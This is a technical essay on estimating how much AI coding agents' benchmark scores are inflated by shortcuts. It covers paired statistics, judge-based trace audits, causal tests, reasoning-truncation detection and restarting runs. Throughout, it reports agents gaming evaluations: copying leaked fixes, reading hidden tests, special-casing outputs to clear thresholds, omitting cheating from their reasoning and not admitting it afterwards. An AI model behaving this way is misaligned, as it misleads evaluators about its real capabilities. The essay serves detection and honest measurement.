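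Each task's difference is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of these differences is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, or (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error.

For Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, n is 731. The published scores correspond to about 637 and 534 passes, so b − c is 103. Jain doesn't report b and c separately. If we assume that b + c is 163, the agent lost 133 tasks and gained 30, and

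standard error = √(163 − 103²/731) / 731 = 12.2 / 731 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the gap is then about 10.8 to 17.4 points. Other assumptions wouldn't change the conclusion. The agent failed 94 tasks in the standard environment, so it could have gained between 0 and 94, and the standard error would be between 1.3 and 2.3 points.

Dan and colleagues publish real counts for a different change, swapping the harness. The open-weight model Inkling solved 64 of the 642 tasks only with the mini-SWE-agent harness and 27 only with the Pi harness. The formula gives a difference of 5.8 points with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 8.6, which matches their published interval.

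SWE-bench Multilingual has fewer tasks, so its gaps are less certain. If 13% of its 300 tasks changed outcome between one run in each harness, the standard error would be about 2 points, and most of the gaps in Cursor's table would be too small to distinguish from zero individually. But all 18 gaps are positive, which would be very unlikely if sealing had no effect.

### The unchanged rerun

An agent's score varies between runs even when nobody changes anything. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han reran agents on 45 hard tasks from the same benchmark and found that a median of 13% of the tasks changed outcome, the same share as when the harness was changed. With the same harness, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 22 tasks in one run and 19 in the next.

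The paired standard error accounts for this randomness in the overall gap, but it doesn't show how many individual changes the seal caused. Suppose a second standard run of Opus 4.8 Max lost 35 tasks and gained 35. The 30 tasks gained in the sealed run would then look like ordinary variation. So would some of the 133 lost, so it would be wrong to say that the agent had needed a shortcut for all of them.

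This mistake is especially easy to make when an evaluator reruns only the flagged passes. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed, and that it passed only 237 of them again with GitHub blocked. The 114 lost passes may overstate the shortcut's effect, because all 351 tasks started as passes and the rerun could only lose passes, not gain them. If 5% of the 351 would have failed in a second run with GitHub open, access to GitHub accounted for about 96 of the lost passes.

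An unchanged rerun can also score differently for reasons unrelated to the seal. The provider may have updated the model between the standard run and the sealed one, or slower servers may have caused more attempts to time out. The standard error doesn't account for such changes, so the evaluator should repeat the standard run at the same time as the sealed one.

Ideally the evaluator repeats the sealed run too. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) runs each baseline three times but most of its modified agents only once to save money, assuming that both vary equally. That assumption is doubtful for a sealed run, because an agent that copies a fix will pass nearly every time, while one that has to write the fix may pass only on some attempts.

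Small gaps are expensive to measure. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Dan and colleagues' Claude Code runs cost an average of $2.90 per task, so nine runs of their 642 tasks would cost nearly $17,000 in each environment. A gap as large as Composer's 20.7 points would be clear from one standard run, one unchanged rerun and one sealed run.

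## Judging from the trace whether the shortcut earned the pass

Reruns are expensive, and they become impossible once a developer withdraws the model. An evaluator who has only the stored records can still try to judge whether the agent passed because of a shortcut. Every rescoring rule depends on such judgements, because somebody has to flag the runs first. Language models do most of the reading, since one trace can fill several megabytes.

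### How HackDetect reaches a verdict

HackDetect, an audit method from Shao and colleagues, keeps the benchmark's specification, the trace, the submitted work and the score record for each run.

HackDetect first reconstructs the rules: what the task was meant to test, what the agent was allowed to use, what was supposed to stay hidden and how the scoring worked. It needs these because the same action can be legitimate on one benchmark and a shortcut on another. For example, reading repository files is a normal part of fixing a bug, but it is a shortcut if one of the files contains the fix.

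A filter then flags possible evidence, such as a read of a private path or an unusual score. It deliberately flags too much and gives no verdicts. In the Ansible run where the agent extracted the hidden tests, the filter also flagged an access to environment variables. The judge model later dismissed that flag because the access happened in a script the agent had written to check its own work.

The judge, GPT-5.5 by default, examines one candidate at a time. It can open other parts of the stored records but can't run commands or rescore anything. It decides whether the benchmark left an exposure, whether the agent used it, and whether the verifier gave credit for the result. Without evidence that the agent used the exposure and that the verifier credited the result, the judge can't call the score misleading unless the scoring was at fault.

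Finally, HackDetect checks the judge's citations against the records and rejects any verdict that cites an event, file or line range that doesn't exist. It also looks for a path from the exposure through the submission to the credit.

| What happened in the run | Did the agent use the exposure? | Did it earn credit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a published sorting network | Yes | Yes | Misleading |
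| Read a hidden file but used nothing from it | Only opened it | No | Not misleading |
| Copied exposed labels and scored zero | Yes | No | Not misleading |
| Submitted nothing and got full marks | No | Yes, through a scoring fault | Misleading |

Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. In some runs, the agent read a held-out file but used nothing from it in the submitted code. HackDetect did not flag those runs, and it matched the human labels on all 21 traces in the test.

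This rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply when the help isn't visible in the agent's code. An agent that reads a hidden test may learn which unusual input to handle, then write code that looks nothing like the test. The judge would have to infer the influence from the order of events, such as the agent adding the special case right after opening the test file.

### A second judge and a test of intent

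Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing traces from five benchmarks. Their software scans each trace for signs such as commands that read the git history, and compares those commands' output with the submission. A primary judge then reads every trace, flagged or not, and labels the pass as legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation.

A second judge challenges this label. If the primary judge accepted the pass, the second one looks for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the primary judge rejected the pass, the second one sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and checks whether the evidence supports them. Another model settles any disagreement. Luo and colleagues report that disagreement changed 7.9% of cases.

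The judges call a pass a violation only if they find evidence of a mechanism (the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation or misrepresented its work), intent (it did so knowingly) and grade relevance (the act affected the graded result or was meant to). In one violation, GPT-5.6 found the commit that had added an Ansible module, displayed the finished code and its tests, and submitted a nearly identical module. In another case, Fable 5 put seven tests in a new file although the grading rubric required an existing one. Luo and colleagues call that pass unearned, but they found no evidence that the agent had gamed anything.

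Intent matters for judging an agent's conduct, but the counterfactual score doesn't depend on it. Whether a pass is labeled by violation or by whether it was earned can make a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex committed violations on only 2 of the 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed, but another 29 passes were unearned without being violations.

The broader label has the opposite problem. It includes gaming attempts that the environment blocked or that had no effect on the verifier, and even patches that changed too many unrelated files. The agent may have earned some of those passes with its own work. An evaluator therefore can't use either label as it stands to count flagged passes for a corrected score.

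### Three causal claims

Suppose a trace shows that an agent displayed a published fix, applied it and passed. An auditor could claim that the agent used the shortcut, that the shortcut contributed to the pass, or that the run would have failed without it. The size of the inflation gap depends on whether the last claim is true.

Lawyers call this last question the but-for test. Under this test, an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

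The but-for test gives strange results when something else would have produced the same outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses two fires approaching a house. Fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. The house would have burned down without fire A, so fire A fails the but-for test, yet most people would say that fire A destroyed the house. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before the other can.

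An agent that copies a fix it could have written itself is in the same situation. We can describe its run with four variables:

- C is 1 if the agent copies the fix.
- K is 1 if the agent could write a working fix itself.
- W is 1 if the agent does write one, which happens when K is 1 and C is 0.
- P is 1 if the run passes, which happens when C or W is 1.

In the recorded run, the agent took the shortcut (C = 1), didn't write its own fix (W = 0) and passed (P = 1). To apply the but-for test, we set C to 0 and work out what would have happened. The agent would still have passed if it was able to write its own fix (K = 1), and failed otherwise (K = 0).

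Halpern and Pearl solve this by testing for dependence under suitable changed circumstances, such as firefighters arriving between the two fires. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the test by allowing other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. In the agent's run, we set C to 0 but keep W at 0, since the agent didn't write a fix. Then P is 0, so copying was an actual cause of the pass, whatever the value of K.

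The trace can therefore support the first two claims, but usually not the third. The commands, the submission and the score record show C, W and P, but not K, because the agent never tried to write the fix. Halpern and Pearl distinguish an actual cause from a necessary one, without which the result would not have occurred. If the agent would have earned a share r of the flagged passes anyway, the shortcut was necessary for the remaining 1 − r. HackDetect's judge looks for actual causes, so counting its positive verdicts doesn't give r.

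Two sufficient causes can also operate together, which is called overdetermination. For example, an agent might fix a bug correctly and also disable the test assertions that were failing. Either change alone would have secured the pass, so neither satisfies the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts each change as a cause, while Halpern's later version counts the two together as the cause and each one as part of it. Under either definition, an evaluator can check whether the agent needed the tampering by restoring the assertions and seeing if the same submission still passes.

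### Traces that come close to the third claim

Some traces contain evidence about what would have happened without the shortcut. In a Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduced an image with a similarity of at least 0.99. By the agent's measurements, its program had reached 0.988. It then compared its output with the reference image, added a special correction for part of one row of pixels, and reached 0.994.

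This is good evidence that the submission would have failed without the correction. It is weaker evidence that the run would have failed, because the agent might have found the real error in its program if it had kept working. Luo and colleagues' judges labelled the pass unearned, with low confidence, and did not label it a violation.

The agent's work before the shortcut can also indicate whether it would have passed anyway. An agent that tried several repairs and failed each time before looking up the answer was probably less likely to succeed alone than one that had nearly finished. But many agents search for the answer near the start, which leaves almost no earlier work to judge from.

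HackDetect's judge therefore doesn't estimate score inflation. A judge model could guess whether the agent would have succeeded without the shortcut, but the hand labels used to check HackDetect don't cover such guesses.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 traces from Frontier Science, the benchmark of scientific research questions. The labels record whether the agent copied from the source paper:

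| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out the answer | 2 | 10 |
| Answered from memory, without tools | 0 | 3 |

HackDetect flagged 31 traces, and 29 of them were real cases of copying (a precision of 0.94). There were 38 cases of copying in total (a recall of 0.76), so it missed about a quarter of them.

Human labels can be doubtful too. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team independently labelled 39 traces as legitimate or unearned and agreed on 34 of them, or 87.2%. But their kappa was only 0.25. Kappa measures how much better two people agree than they would by chance:

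κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. One annotator was the harsher in every disagreement, and given that, the published figures fit only one breakdown:

| | Milder annotator: unearned | Milder annotator: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Harsher annotator: unearned** | 33 | 5 |
| **Harsher annotator: legitimate** | 0 | 1 |

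One annotator called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the other called 33 unearned. Two people assigning labels at random at those rates would agree about 83% of the time. The formula then gives (0.872 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or 0.25. Luo and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa of 0.74, which assumes that chance agreement is 50%.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The annotators nearly always gave the same label, mainly because both judged nearly all the passes unearned. They agreed much less on the harder question of which passes were legitimate. The more lenient annotator accepted six, and the stricter one accepted only one of those.

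The same imbalance weakens the check on the judges. When the annotators also had to say whether an unearned pass was reward hacking, they agreed on 31 traces, and the judges matched them on all 31. By the breakdown above, 30 of those passes were unearned and one was legitimate. The result is encouraging about the judges' ability to find unearned passes, but one legitimate pass is too few to estimate how often they would wrongly reject honest work. The check also leaves out the eight traces on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the difficult ones.

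### Correcting the Frontier Science rate

HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 passing Frontier Science traces, or 67.0%. It misses some copying and wrongly flags some honest work, so the true rate may differ. Epidemiologists often use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct for the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this estimator to judge models.

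The correction requires two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the test detects, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true rate, the test should flag this share of traces:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is the real cases it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives:

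θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HackDetect's sensitivity was 29/38, or 0.763. Leaving out the three answers from memory, its specificity was 10/12, or 0.833. The corrected rate is therefore:

θ = (0.670 + 0.833 − 1) / (0.763 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.503 / 0.596 = 0.844

The correction raises the rate from 67.0% to 84.4%, because HackDetect missed copying more often than it flagged copying that hadn't happened. The labels cover only copying from the source, and the 67.0% also includes a few other shortcuts, but this mismatch is small.

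The uncertainty is much larger. Both error rates come from only 50 traces, and the formula divides their errors by 0.596, a number usually called J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/J², so a less accurate judge makes the result much less certain. The usual approximation for the variance adds the contributions from the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity:

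variance = (0.00045 + 0.00339 + 0.00028) / 0.596² ≈ 0.0116

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 10.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 63% to 105%, although a rate above 100% is impossible. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, intervals based on this kind of normal approximation perform poorly. Uncertainty about the sensitivity accounts for over four fifths of the variance, so labelling more copied traces would reduce it far more than auditing more unlabelled ones. If the true sensitivity were 67%, the corrected rate would be 100%.

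A second correction uses the same labels to estimate the share of copied traces separately among those HackDetect flagged and those it didn't. In the hand-labelled set, 29 of the 31 flagged traces were copied, as were 9 of the 22 unflagged ones. Applying those shares to the full set gives about 310 copied traces among the 331 flagged and 67 among the other 163, or 76% of the total. The two corrections differ because HackDetect flagged only 58% of the hand-labelled traces, compared with 67% of the full set. If the 53 hand-labelled traces are a random sample of the 494, the second correction is better, and its interval is roughly 67% to 85%. The Rogan–Gladen correction is better if the mix of copied and honest traces differs between the hand-labelled and full sets but HackDetect's error rates are the same in both.

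Either correction could change the score considerably. The two models in this audit, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, passed 494 of 960 attempts, or 51%. If only the flagged passes are recounted as failures, the score falls to 17%. If 76% of the passes were copied, it would be 12%, and if 84% were, 8%. We still can't tell from these scores how many of the questions the models could have answered alone, because every copied pass is counted as a failure.

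An evaluator also can't use the Frontier Science error rates for other benchmarks. HackDetect flagged 9.5% of the traces from FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, and correcting that figure with the Frontier Science error rates gives −12%, an impossible value. A specificity of 83% would also produce about 17 false alarms per 100 honest traces, but HackDetect flagged none of the 820 traces in five other groups, so its specificity must be higher on those benchmarks.

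The same problem affects comparisons between models. HackDetect flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of Kimi's. If its error rates are the same for both models, the corrected rates are 81% and 89%, and the gap grows from 4.7 to 7.9 points. But if HackDetect caught 72% of GPT-5.5's copying and 77% of Kimi's, the corrected rates would be 87% and 88%. A small difference in how openly the two models copy could account for nearly all of the apparent gap.

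### The agent's own account

Asking the agent whether it had cheated would take much less work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tried this on its hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

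In many of these answers, models admitted the action but described it as allowed, and AISI suggests that some may have misunderstood the rules. An auditor can therefore learn more by asking which files the agent opened than by asking whether it cheated, and can check the answer against the trace. A model's claim that it would have solved the task anyway deserves even less weight, because no record can confirm it.

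A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, was not reliable either, because models often didn't mention the cheating action there. Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the one that counted as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Such reasoning is useful evidence of intent, but its absence doesn't show that a run was free of cheating.

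AISI instead used a monitor model that reads the actions as well as the reasoning, and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can also hide a shortcut inside reasoning that looks normal. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detection method called TRACE. It is based on the idea that using a shortcut is usually easier than solving the problem, so a model that uses one should be able to give the rewarded answer early in its reasoning, however long that reasoning is.

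To measure this, they cut the reasoning off at several points and force the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, they sample five answers at each point and average their rewards. They then plot the reward against the share of the reasoning kept and use the area under the curve as the score.

Suppose a model gets average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under this curve is about 0.28. If another model gets 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, the area is about 0.98, and most of its reasoning can't have been necessary for the answer. TRACE flags a response when its area is above the average for the same model before training. This assumes that the model didn't cheat before training.

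Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this on small models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one mathematics set-up, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The models learned to use it while writing reasoning that seemed to derive it. On a mixture of problems with and without the leak, TRACE had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model reading the reasoning. On a similar coding test, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a model reading the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

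These results are impressive, but they concern whether the model used the leak, not whether it needed it. The researchers counted a response as cheating if the model failed when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. A model that always copies will fail this test even on a problem it could have solved. Removing the leak would come closer to the but-for test, although a model trained to copy may have lost the habit of solving problems.

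A high TRACE score is also ambiguous when the task is easy, because a model that knows the answer at once can give it early without any shortcut and would have passed anyway. Wang, Joshi and colleagues note that writing long reasoning on easy problems inflates a model's score, and they suggest adjusting the threshold using problems known to contain no leak.

The experiments used single mathematics and coding answers, not long agent runs in which the model opens files and runs commands. The method also needs access to the model's full reasoning and the ability to restart it partway through, so stored traces alone aren't enough. Outside evaluators often lack that access, and even AISI didn't have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

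## Restarting a run from just before the shortcut

Rerunning the whole task in a sealed environment makes an agent that copied a fix try to write its own, but the new attempt may differ from the original run from the first step onward. An evaluator can instead restore the recorded run to just before the agent reached the exposed fix, block access to it, and let the agent continue.

### The procedure and the estimate

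The evaluator chooses a branch point in the trace, restores the files, running programs and message history as they were at that point, and blocks the shortcut. The agent then continues from this state many times, with fresh randomness each time and the budget the original run had left at the branch point. The verifier grades each continuation, and the evaluator checks that none of them used another shortcut.

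If s of K continuations pass, the estimated chance that this run would have passed without the shortcut is:

v = s / K

standard error = √(v(1 − v) / K)

Suppose 13 of 20 continuations pass. Then v is 0.65, with a standard error of 0.107, and the flagged pass adds 0.35 of a pass to the inflation gap. Wilson's method, which works better than the standard error for small samples, gives a 95% interval for v of 0.43 to 0.82. If none of the 20 passed, the formula would give a standard error of zero, but Wilson's interval would still run from 0 to 0.16.

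You can learn little about a run from a single continuation, because agents' actions quickly diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action from recorded runs of web-browsing agents. At the next step, the agents chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time.

A corrected benchmark score needs fewer continuations per run, because the errors average out across runs. The 100-task agent had 40 clean and 40 flagged passes. If the evaluator continues each flagged pass five times and 125 of the 200 continuations pass, r is 0.625 and the corrected score is 65. The standard error from the continuations is at most 1.4 points. The evaluator should also restart any runs that used the exposure and still failed, since some might have passed without it.

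### Replaying failed runs to find the mistake

No study appears to have used restarts to score shortcuts. Luo and colleagues had agents attempt each repaired task from the beginning, and *Glasseek* describes no restart partway through a run. Researchers have developed the procedure mainly to find the step where a failed run went wrong.

In the closest match, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight Qwen model eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They took 47 failed runs on tasks the model sometimes solved, restarted each run from many points, and estimated the chance of success at each point, using an average of 331 continuations per run. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search led the agent to the wrong class. The agent passed in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that search, compared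 with none of 32 from just after it. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the estimated chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit.

Shen and colleagues also had four frontier models read the traces and mark the first mistake. They tested 95 of the marked steps and found that the chance of success had not fallen at 64 of them. This is a reason to distrust a judge model that reads a trace and guesses whether the agent would have passed without its shortcut.

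In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the agent's action instead of its environment. A model with access to the correct answer proposes a better action for each step in turn, and the agents continue from there. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. The researchers labelled over 2,000 runs using this method and by planting faults in successful runs, then trained a small model to find decisive errors from the trace alone. The trained model identified the right step 21% of the time on the handcrafted part of Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs.

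Their algorithm tries each correction once and stops at the first success, so it can misidentify the cause of a failure by chance. If an agent has a 10% chance of recovering by itself on each replay, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven useless corrections will appear to work.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three continuations after each edit to an agent's plan or instructions. The share of continuations that succeeded ranged from 17.6% on the harder sets of web and research questions to 49% on school mathematics. On the three sets of web and research questions, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. Blocking an exposure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

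An agent may also succeed simply because it got another try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and run five continuations. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, and they subtract its pass rate from that of the replacement. On 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, the best of 13 models raised the pass rate by 51.3 points over the placebo with a single replacement action.

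The equivalent placebo for a shortcut is to restore the same state and leave the fix exposed. An agent that copies the fix again should pass nearly every time. If it copies the fix and still fails, the evaluator has probably restored something incorrectly.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the restart with a model's prediction. It prompts a model to imagine a correction and the next three to five turns, then predict whether the task would succeed. Nobody runs the imagined turns, so the method can't measure a pass rate. It found the right step in 47% of automatically generated cases and 29% of handcrafted ones. According to the paper, an AI system did about 95% of the work on it.

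Restarts are also useful in training. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) branches coding runs at selected steps to work out which actions to reward. In one example, a run failed because of a typo in an error message, but a continuation with a slightly different edit passed.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

A restart is simplest when there is no environment to restore. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they chose one correct and one incorrect solution, then generated 100 continuations from each sentence of the reasoning. Sentences with planning or reconsideration of an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences with calculations.

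The researchers also tried cutting the reasoning off and forcing an immediate answer, as the TRACE method does. By that measure, the calculations seemed to matter most. But forcing an answer understates the model's chances of answering correctly when it hasn't yet done a necessary step but would have done it later. Anyone estimating what an agent would have scored without a shortcut should therefore let the agent finish.

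### Choosing the branch point

In the OpenLibrary case from Shao and colleagues, branching just before the agent checked out the finished files would be too late, because by then it had already read the fix. Branching just after the agent searched the repository's history would still leave the commit's title in the message history.

A title or a list of changed files can help even if it doesn't contain the answer. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, ran the closest experiment to blocking an exposure. They recorded a search agent answering 1,000 questions, then deleted one document it had read and reran the search from that point. They did this for 23,322 document readings, one at a time. In about 36% of them, the document helped the agent, even though a model given only that document answered the question no better than it did with no document. For a question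 about the sixth governor of Hawaii, one such passage supplied only the name Linda Lingle, which the agent needed for its next search. The 36% includes very small effects, but the example shows why a branch point should come before the first clue.

A clue can also keep influencing a model's answer after it is removed from the prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, led a model to a wrong answer. They chose reasoning that never mentioned the hint, pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model usually gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more sentences. An evaluator who branches at the first explicit mention of a leaked answer may therefore be too late, and should look for the first time the agent could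 have seen it.

Even a branch point before the first clue may come after the agent has decided to look for one. Suppose an agent plans at step 3 to find the published fix and finds it at step 15. At step 14 it knows nothing about the fix, but it hasn't studied the bug either. A restart from step 14 measures the chances of an agent that has wasted 11 steps. A restart from step 2 lets the agent choose again, although it will often make the same choice. Macar and colleagues found that models tend to rewrite important planning sentences that have been deleted, so removing the plan from the history may achieve little.

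If a run contains several shortcuts, the evaluator should branch before the first one. Roth and colleagues had models play series of ten Wordle games with a memory that carried over between games, and found that once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

The evaluator must also decide whether the steps a run has already wasted count against its continuations. Shen and colleagues gave each continuation only the steps left from the original 100-step budget, and 31% of continuations ran out. When they repeated ten of the runs with the full budget, the largest drop in the chance of success sometimes moved to a later step, so part of the apparent damage had come from the shrinking budget. For a shortcut, using the remaining budget estimates this run's chance of success after its lost time, while a full budget is closer to what the agent could do if it started work on the bug at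 the branch point.

### Restoring the run faithfully

The saved state has to include more than files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if a system rolls back only the files, running programs may still hold in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) take about ten seconds to restore but leave out running programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) also copies the programs, memory and network state.

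An evaluator who has no saved state can start a fresh container and repeat the recorded commands. Shen and colleagues did this and compared every output with the original. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs (74%), and the others printed values that changed each time. Dropping such runs creates the same missing-data problem as dropping flagged runs. Many stored traces aren't detailed enough to replay at all. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published logs of two earlier studies because the logs contained only the agents' messages, so they had to collect new failures.

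Rewriting the message history is riskier than cutting it short. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted models' stated preferences and presented it as the models' own. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, and in that test it never disowned text it had written. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning a problem. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had little effect on its decisions, while sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. An evaluator who replaces "I'll look for the published fix" with "I'll debug this myself" may therefore learn mainly how the model reacts to a sentence it wouldn't have written.

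If the evaluator only cuts the history, the remaining text is all the agent's own work, but reloading can still alter it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that their evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags when judging who had written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed the results.

Blocking the shortcut can also reveal the test to the agent. An error message that mentions an evaluation might make the agent more careful or lead it to look for another route. An empty search result is less suspicious, as long as it fits what the agent has already seen. If the agent listed the later commits before the branch point and they then disappear, it has good reason to wonder why, so the evaluator would do better to branch before the listing.

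### Choosing between a restart and a full rerun

A restart estimates what would have happened in this run, while a full rerun estimates how often the agent solves the task. An agent might fix a bug in half of its fresh attempts but have little chance of fixing it in a run where it has already settled on the wrong diagnosis. Shen and colleagues measured both quantities for 30 failed runs. Continuing gave a 26% chance of success, while fresh runs with the same remaining budget passed 39% of the time. They chose points where starting again looked better, so the difference isn't typical.

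Restarting the run gives better evidence of whether the agent needed the shortcut in that run, and it turns the but-for test into a probability that the agent would have passed without the shortcut. The pass rate over fresh attempts is more useful for choosing an agent for new work.

Restarting a run avoids repeating the steps before the branch point, but this saves little if the agent looked for the answer early. Running 20 continuations of each of the 40 flagged passes would take 800 partial runs, whereas repeating the whole benchmark once would take 100 full runs. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, reduces the number of runs by starting with four continuations per checkpoint and going up to 16 only where the result is close to its threshold.

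Restarting only the flagged passes gives a less noisy estimate than rerunning every task, because the clean runs keep their original results. If 13% of tasks changed outcome by chance, as in Liu and Han's reruns, about eight of the 60 tasks without a shortcut would change in a full rerun. This would add about 2.8 points of noise to the estimated gap. Continuing each flagged pass five times would avoid that noise.

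If the evaluator restarts every run that reached the exposure, the corrected score should on average match the score from full sealed reruns. A much higher score from the restarts would suggest that the agents had already learned something useful by the branch points, while a much lower one would suggest that the restoration had put them at a disadvantage.

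## Estimating from other tasks, hidden tests and other models

A sealed environment can stop an agent from looking up an answer, but it can't remove the effect of answers the model saw in training. If the training data included the published fix for a bug, that exposure can't be undone by rerunning or restarting the agent. In his LeakScale experiment, Singh avoided this problem by training two copies of each model on different answers. Outside evaluators can't do that with a frontier model, so they have to estimate its score from other tasks, other tests or other models.

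### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested for memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details from each model. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for one task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

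This questioning shows that a model has seen a task, but not that the memory helps it in an ordinary run, when nobody is prompting it to recall the task. GPT-5.2's attempts at the tasks are better evidence that memory helps. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never explicitly requested. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced it.

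Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But subtracting 6.2 points from GPT-5.2's score wouldn't correct it, because the model may have guessed some of the missing details and may have used its memory on ordinary tasks, where nobody would notice. OpenAI gave no corrected score. It stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning never produced a complete word-for-word fix.

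### Fresh tasks matched to the old ones

Evaluators can instead write new tasks that resemble the old ones and measure how far the score falls. The fall equals the inflation gap only if the new tasks are equally hard and test the same skill. Most estimates from outside the original task depend on some version of this assumption, which evaluators can partly check.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that current models have mastered. Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing.

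Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems matched the old ones in three ways. People paid to find the odd one out among four old problems and one new one succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models released before GSM8k each scored about the same on both sets. This last check is the most direct, because those models can't have memorised the old problems, but it is weak because models that old solve few problems in either set.

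If the two sets do differ in difficulty, a model or person without access to the exposure can show by how much:

gap = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

Suppose A, the suspected model, scores 80% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones, while B, which had no access, scores 50% and 42%. B's 8-point drop must come from difficulty, which leaves 12 points of A's 20-point drop to attribute to exposure. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger than the other.

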